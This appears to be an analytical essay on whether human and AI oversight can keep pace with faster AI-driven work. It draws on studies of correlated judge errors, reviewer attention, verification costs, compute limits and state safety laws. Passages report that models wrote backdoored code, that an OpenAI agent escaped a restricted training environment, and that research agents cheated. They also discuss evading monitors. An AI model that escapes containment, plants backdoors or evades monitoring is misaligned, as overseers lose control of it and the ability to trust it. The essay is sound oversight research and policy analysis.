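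Engels and colleagues used models that are now well out of date, and the games are crude. The models' backdoors were often obvious to people, and role-playing an AI's escape is very different from escaping. The more lasting result is that oversight scales differently in different tasks. In debate, models with more general ability were better judges, but they were no better at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, although those backdoors were no better hidden.

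A developer can avoid the gap in ability by using a model as strong as the one it checks. Anthropic did this when Claude Opus 4.8 searched the records of its own research agents for cheating. But the checker may then make the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

### Copies of a checker share its mistakes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

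chance that both accept = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1%. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers, which would raise the figure to about 3.3%. The second model would still catch two-thirds of the first one's mistakes, but more than three times as many would get through as if their errors were independent.

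The study tested 15 openly available models on five sets of factual claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families, a common remedy, helped little. In one set of tests, based on the models' internal activity instead of their answers, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as how different the models were.

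A larger panel has the same problem. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is ρ, then *n* judges are worth

independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 between nine AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and clearly better on two others. Panels can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI to label products for online shops, 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than any single judge.

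AI models may share more mistakes as they improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

People presumably make somewhat different mistakes from AI, which is a reason to keep them involved. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a researcher who notices 80% of hazards and an AI that notices 70%. If their errors are independent, only 6% of hazards escape both. With a correlation of 0.3, Gorbett's formula gives 11.5%, still much lower than the 20% the researcher would miss alone. This assumes she looks just as carefully when she has the AI's help.

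### What people notice in the minutes that remain

Amdahl's law treats all human minutes as equally useful. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this assumption with 36 people who supervised a coding agent on short Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions.

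The participants caught 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who caught the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the gap doesn't prove that looking for longer would have helped the others.

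A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that. Participants also improved between rounds, catching 28% of defects in the first and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice could explain part of the improvement.

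If alertness fades after one success, it is likely to fade much further when an AI is right hundreds of times in a row. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises older research which found that people who monitor machines detect fewer problems as problems become rarer and the shift gets longer, and check less as a system becomes more reliable. Better AI can therefore make the human part of a review less effective even if the reviewer spends the same 12 minutes.

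Experienced developers also take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that they assume an agent's plan reliably describes what it will do, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time when the agent is usually right, but they fail in the cases that a human reviewer is there to catch.

Better tools may save time without making people more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that lists a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent made. Twelve people found errors faster with it than with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. Their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A team could use the saved time to check more items, but a reviewer who feels more confident in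 a wrong answer is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

Most of this evidence comes from small experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on overseeing AI relies largely on artificial tasks and conceptual arguments. A professional responsible for a system may take more care than a volunteer with six short exercises, but she may also be more tired and have more to check.

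### If checking becomes the scarce input

When work becomes much easier to produce but not to check, checking limits how much useful work gets done. *NOVA* (2026) derives this for scientific discovery. If verifying a candidate takes far more resources than generating one, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many can be verified. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Terence Tao expects the same in his field and wants mathematicians to build systems in which software does more of the checking.

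Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

The outcome is known within milliseconds when a program fails to compile, but only after years for a business strategy. A company uses AI when that costs less than employing a person, and has an expert check the result when the check costs less than the company is willing to pay. This gives four kinds of task:

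| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI costs less than a person | "Safe industrial zone" | "Runaway risk zone" |
| AI costs more than a person | "Human artisan zone" | "Pure tacit zone" |

Suppose a safety assessment costs $2,000 to write by hand and $20 to write with AI, and an expert check costs $1,500. If the company expects to lose only $1,000 from a bad assessment, it will use the AI and skip the check, even if other people could lose far more. Catalini and colleagues call such cases the "runaway risk zone" and predict that it will grow, because computing power grows faster than human expertise.

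They also expect fewer people to become experts who can check AI's work, because junior staff learn by doing the routine work that AI may take over. Hiring more experienced experts may not lower the cost of checking. If an expert with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much.

The theory's central claim is partly true by definition. Once a machine can do a check, such as testing whether a program works, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as production. They reserve "verification" for whatever machines can't yet check, so it depends on people. This definition doesn't tell us how much checking is left for people or how fast that amount is shrinking, and we would need to know both to apply Amdahl's law.

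An extension of their model lets AI do the verifying, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. Checking then stays scarce only if AI checks are unreliable. They argue that shared blind spots make AI checks unreliable, but they assume the effect is large without measuring it. The experiments on shared errors suggest that a second AI checker catches fewer mistakes than it would if its errors were independent, but still catches many.

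The formula for the cost of verifying is open to dispute too. Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the waiting time because whoever approves a piece of work is responsible for it until the outcome is known. But an engineer who approves a bridge doesn't charge for every year it stands. She relies on calculations and tests that predict how it will hold up, and better tests can lower the cost of checking long before the outcome is known. Catalini and colleagues only sketch the extensions and don't fit the model to data. They also accept that in some areas, including mathematical proofs and protein folding, checking a result is far cheaper than understanding how the AI produced it.

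MIT Sloan reports that Catalini recommends investing in tools that monitor AI's output and bringing people back in when needed. This approach doesn't require people to check everything.

### When would human hours stop being the limit?

Human hours stop limiting oversight when the human time needed per item falls at least as fast as the number of items grows. If output rises tenfold, a review that took a person 12 minutes can now take no more than 72 seconds. The AI's checking must also be good enough to make up for the human review it replaces.

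On correctness, formal proofs already meet both conditions. People agree on a short statement once, and machines can then check a proof of any length against it. Ordinary software meets them only partly. Tests can enforce written requirements, but silent defects involve requirements that the tests leave out. At Anthropic, AI reviewers examine nearly every code change, but each change still takes some human time because a person approves it.

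OpenAI's monitor of AI agents had passed only about 1,000 of tens of millions of sessions to people, so human hours no longer limit how many sessions get read. They still limit how much the company can learn about what the monitor misses. If people read about 3,000 randomly chosen sessions that a monitor cleared and find no serious problems, that is good evidence that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared sessions contains one, whether the monitor cleared 100,000 sessions or 100 million. At five minutes per session, the reading would take 250 hours.

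But if the laboratory can tolerate only a fixed number of missed problems, the sample has to grow with the output. A limit of 100 missed problems allows a rate of one in 1,000 across 100,000 sessions, but only one in a million across 100 million. To check the lower rate, people would have to read about 3 million sessions, which would take 250,000 hours, and recognise every problem in them. The laboratory therefore has to rely on planted failures and simulated attacks, which test only the kinds of problem that someone has thought of.

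Decisions about whether a frontier model is safe are furthest from meeting the conditions. Nobody has written a statement of "this model is honest" that a machine could check the way Lean checks a theorem. People still have to judge whether the tests are good enough, and do so again when a new model can do something the old tests didn't cover.

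## Which rules turn faster work into more checking?

New lanes on a busy urban highway fill up partly because drivers aren't charged for the delay they cause. Someone who joins a slow road loses a few minutes and also slows down everyone behind her. Several cities have therefore charged drivers to enter the centre, so that people stay away or travel at another time if the trip isn't worth the price.

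### Charging for road space

Stockholm tried a congestion charge for six months from January 2006 and made it permanent in 2007, after a referendum. *The Stockholm Congestion-Charging Trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009) reports that about 22% fewer vehicles crossed the zone's boundary during the trial, compared with a target of 10–15%.

*The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) followed the traffic until mid-2011 and found that the reduction had grown slightly, after allowing for outside influences. The benefit of a new lane usually shrinks over a similar period. Drivers could avoid the charge by buying cars that ran on alternative fuels, which were exempt until the end of 2008, and the exemption substantially increased sales of those cars.

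Drivers' responses to congestion charges vary. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* compares Stockholm with Gothenburg, which has charged drivers since 2013. Over time, drivers became more sensitive to the charge in Stockholm and less sensitive in Gothenburg. When Stockholm extended its charge to a major bypass in 2016, drivers responded less strongly than they had to the original charge.

London has charged drivers to enter a central zone since February 2003. Five years later, Transport for London, the city's transport authority, reported that about a fifth fewer vehicles were entering the zone than before the charge, but that congestion had returned to its old level. It attributed this to roadworks and to changes that gave more of the road to buses and pedestrians, which had taken up the space the charge freed.

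New York's congestion toll began in January 2025. In the toll's first year, the MTA, which runs the city's public transport, counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering Manhattan south of 60th Street, a fall of 11%. The distance people drove inside the zone fell by only about 7%, according to 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC*. Particle.news' *One Year In, NYC Congestion Pricing Cuts Traffic 11%* reports that travel times at the main crossings improved by an average of 23%, but buses inside the zone sped up by only 2–3%. It also reports that speed gains inside the zone were uneven because taxis had become busier. One year of results can't show whether the gains will last.

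The toll also moved some traffic to quieter hours. Large trucks pay $21.60 by day and $5.40 at night, and Streetsblog NYC's *How congestion pricing proved the haters wrong* (2026) reports that the lower night rate seems to have encouraged overnight deliveries. A review queue would benefit from a similar discount for work submitted at quieter times, because work that arrives in bursts waits longest.

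### What each rule does to the team's day

Rules for AI work can limit how much comes in, reserve a share of resources for safety, hold work back until it meets a standard, or require some check of everything. The team that divides its day between producing and checking shows how these differ. Before AI, it spent six hours producing six units and two hours checking them. AI then made producing four times faster but left checking as it was. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the rules work out as follows:

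| Rule | Units a day | Checking per unit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 24 | 5 |
| At most 12 units a day | 12 | 10 to 25 |
| A quarter of working time goes to checking | 24 | 5 |
| No unit leaves without 20 minutes of checking | 13.7 | 20 |
| Every unit gets some check | 24 | 5 |

Only the 20-minute standard keeps checking in proportion to output. Requiring the team to spend a quarter of its day on checking makes no difference because it already did. Requiring some check of every unit would help a team that had been skipping half of them, but this team already looked at them all.

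### Limits on what comes in

A cap allows closer checking but doesn't require it. Under the cap, the team produces its 12 units in three hours and has five hours left. If it spends all five on checking, each unit gets 25 minutes, more than before AI. If it keeps to its old two hours of checking, each unit gets ten minutes, and the other three hours go to something else, as London's road space did.

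How well a cap works also depends on what it counts. STOC limited each author to five papers and still received twice as many submissions as before. If a company capped pull requests, its engineers could put more code into each one.

A charge works differently, by making each extra unit less attractive to produce. Suppose a company withholds a share τ of the credit for every unit and returns the total to the team as a fixed bonus. The team is no worse off overall, but an hour of producing now earns it *a* × (1 − τ) units of credit instead of *a*. The earlier formula for scrutiny per unit becomes

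S/Q = c^σ × (a × (1 − τ) ÷ b)^(−σ)

With *a/b* at 4, a charge of 75% brings the term in brackets back to 1, so each unit gets its old 20 minutes of checking whatever the value of σ. At σ = 1, a charge of 10% would raise checking only from 5 minutes to about 5.6. A token fee for review would therefore hardly help, and the charge needed to keep checking at 20 minutes rises every time production gets faster.

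The limits proposed for AI laboratories mostly concern computing power. Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research and a possible way to slow development, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The company has discussed limiting the share of computing power available to AI research agents. AI-driven research used about 12% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

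Any such limit needs a definition of the work it restricts, and companies have a reason to relabel their work, much as Stockholm's drivers had a reason to buy exempt cars. For example, a company could label an experiment that trains agents to follow long instructions as either safety research or capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to work despite this incentive. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit, and they exclude activities that use little computing power.

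A rule that counted everything an AI company does would be the simplest and the hardest to evade. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower rule because it lets companies put their remaining computing power into safety and lets outsiders keep using the models. They would drop the exemption for safety work if judging what qualifies proved too hard.

Even a perfect definition would not hold output constant. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than anything else. If so, a laboratory with the same computers would produce more capable models each year, and the limit would have to tighten to have the same effect.

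### A fixed share for safety

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes the complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported in May 2024 that it had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

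Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk as the company's total grew, because the 20% applied only to what the company had in mid-2023. After a tenfold increase, the team's share would be 2%.

No frontier developer appears to have a public commitment of this kind in force now. Anthropic has at least published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in the week of 13–20 July 2026, and it mentioned reserving resources for safety as one possible use of such figures. The 6% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all its computing power. It also covers only one week, and a single large training run could change it a lot. A low share doesn't necessarily mean neglect, because many safety experiments use small models and depend more on researchers' attention than on computing time.

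Enforcing a fixed share of hours or computing power for checking increases checking only in proportion to the total. In the two-activity model, if producing became four times faster, the team would have to raise the share of its day spent on checking from 25% to 57% to keep spending 20 minutes checking each unit. If producing became ten times faster, the share would have to rise to 77%. A fixed share keeps scrutiny per unit constant only if checking speeds up as much as producing does.

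That may be realistic for machine checking. OpenAI's monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they watch, so the amount of monitoring grows with the agents' work. A promise to keep that ratio would do more for scrutiny per item than a promise to give 20% of computing power to safety in general. A company could meet the general promise by running more safety experiments that nobody has time to read. Keeping the ratio would still leave human reviewers with more alerts.

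### Holding a model back until it passes

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company must have before going further. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a standard can stop a release.

If a standard requires a set amount of checking for every model, checking grows in proportion to the number of models, and faster work produces more models only as far as the checkers can keep up. But most standards require a result, such as a low rate of deception, and AI makes it easy to try again after a failure. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models. If a developer makes 20 unsafe versions and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To prevent this, the developer would need to limit the number of attempts or keep a final test that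 it uses only once.

The company also writes its own framework and can change it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI is being honest about competitive pressure, but the provision could let the least careful developer lower the standard for others.

A common standard would reduce this problem. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

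A limit on capability has an advantage over a test before release because it also covers models that a company uses only internally. In the two-activity model, the limit is meant to keep *a* from rising until *b* has caught up. If the two rise together, scrutiny per unit stays the same for any value of σ, so the rule would work even for a team that readily gives up checking for output. The rule limits capability rather than speed of production, but more capable agents tend to produce more.

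Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure. When a model reads a text, it gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

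Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, called loss an excellent research tool but said it measures a model before reinforcement learning, which gives the model much of its ability to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

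Kaplan also thinks developers could very easily evade the limit by training in a way that makes the loss look worse while the model stays just as capable. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks models practise on, and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

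These are strong objections to using loss alone, because a limit based on it would have put real models in the wrong order. They are weaker objections to the proposal as a whole, because Jakub Pachocki's original version combined loss with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most directly relevant to oversight, because a model that more often evades monitors needs better ones before it does more work, however well it predicts text.

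The proposal lacks the details needed to enforce it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary named after the proposal, that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That is too harsh for an opening offer, but the proposal can't slow anyone down until developers agree on a number for the limit.

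### What three states require

State laws already have dates and penalties. The Paypers, a business news site, set out the duties in California and New York in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in July:

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
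| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than such a developer's average daily revenue.

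These laws widen coverage. California also requires companies to publish a report on each new frontier model they release, describing how they assessed its risks. But the law doesn't set a minimum number of testing hours, so a developer could double its releases, halve the testing of each, and still comply.

Coverage also depends on how the law defines a frontier model. California counts a model as one if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 calculations. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If he and the law count calculations the same way, California wouldn't require a report on those models. Anthropic publishes reports on them anyway, but another company might not.

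The deadlines for reporting an incident, 72 hours and 15 days, start only once the company knows about it, and some of the 2026 incidents took months to come to light. A developer that looks less closely will find less to report, so the duty to report works best when someone else checks how closely the developer is looking.

Illinois's audits could provide that check, but the law requires only one audit a year for each developer, however many models it releases. Suppose the auditors spend 2,000 hours at a company. They would have about 286 hours per model if it released seven models a year, as Anthropic did in 2025, and 125 if it released 16, as Anthropic did in 2026. The audit adds reviewing hours, but those hours don't have to increase with the number of models. A law could make them increase by requiring a minimum amount of independent testing for each new model.

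An audit also needs to be usable by its readers. Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

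Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. This checking would be more continuous than an annual audit, but it is voluntary.

The state laws may not last in their present form. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing nothing. Anthropic argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to play a larger part. Overriding state law is compatible with that argument only if the federal duties are stronger than the state duties they replace.

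### Paperwork, rivals and delay

If rules require documents, companies will produce them, and AI can now write a long safety report in minutes. Companies may then spend their review time showing that they complied. British audit firms similarly counted how many teams used a tool instead of measuring whether it improved audits.

The remedy is to require a result that is hard to produce without real checking. An auditor could plant a hundred known failures in the records of a company's AI agents, without telling the monitoring staff which ones, and publish the share they caught. A company would find it hard to present a 40% catch rate as a success. These audits would take more work than reading a framework, partly because companies would tune their monitors to the kinds of failure they expected, and the auditor would have to keep inventing new ones.

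Competition is a more serious problem. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its agents escaped from a restricted training environment. Constantin reports that the company says this came "at a real competitive cost". A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and people then use the less careful company's model. Similarly, a driver who stays home to ease congestion leaves room for someone else, whereas a toll applies to everyone who wants to enter.

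A shared rule removes the disadvantage only among the companies it covers, and only if they can tell whether the others comply. State laws bind any large developer that operates in the state, but not a laboratory that sells nothing there. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Until they do, rules that take little time, such as incident reports, will be easier to keep than rules that could halt a training run for months.

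Delay can also withhold benefits. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and calls that worry misplaced. He concludes that releasing models step by step is the best way to learn about them. But GPT-2 could do very little, so its safe release is almost no evidence that it would be safe to release a model that can break into computer systems. Altman partly accepts this, since he expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

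Whether it's worth delaying a new model to check it depends on how likely the model is to have a serious fault. Suppose the model would bring benefits worth $1 million a day, so that a four-week check costs $28 million. If one model in 20 has a fault that would do $1 billion of harm, and the check catches 80% of such faults, it prevents $40 million of harm on average, which justifies the delay. If only one model in 50 has such a fault, the check prevents $16 million of harm on average, which is less than it costs. But if AI could do the same check in two weeks, the cost would fall to $14 million, and the check would be worthwhile even then.
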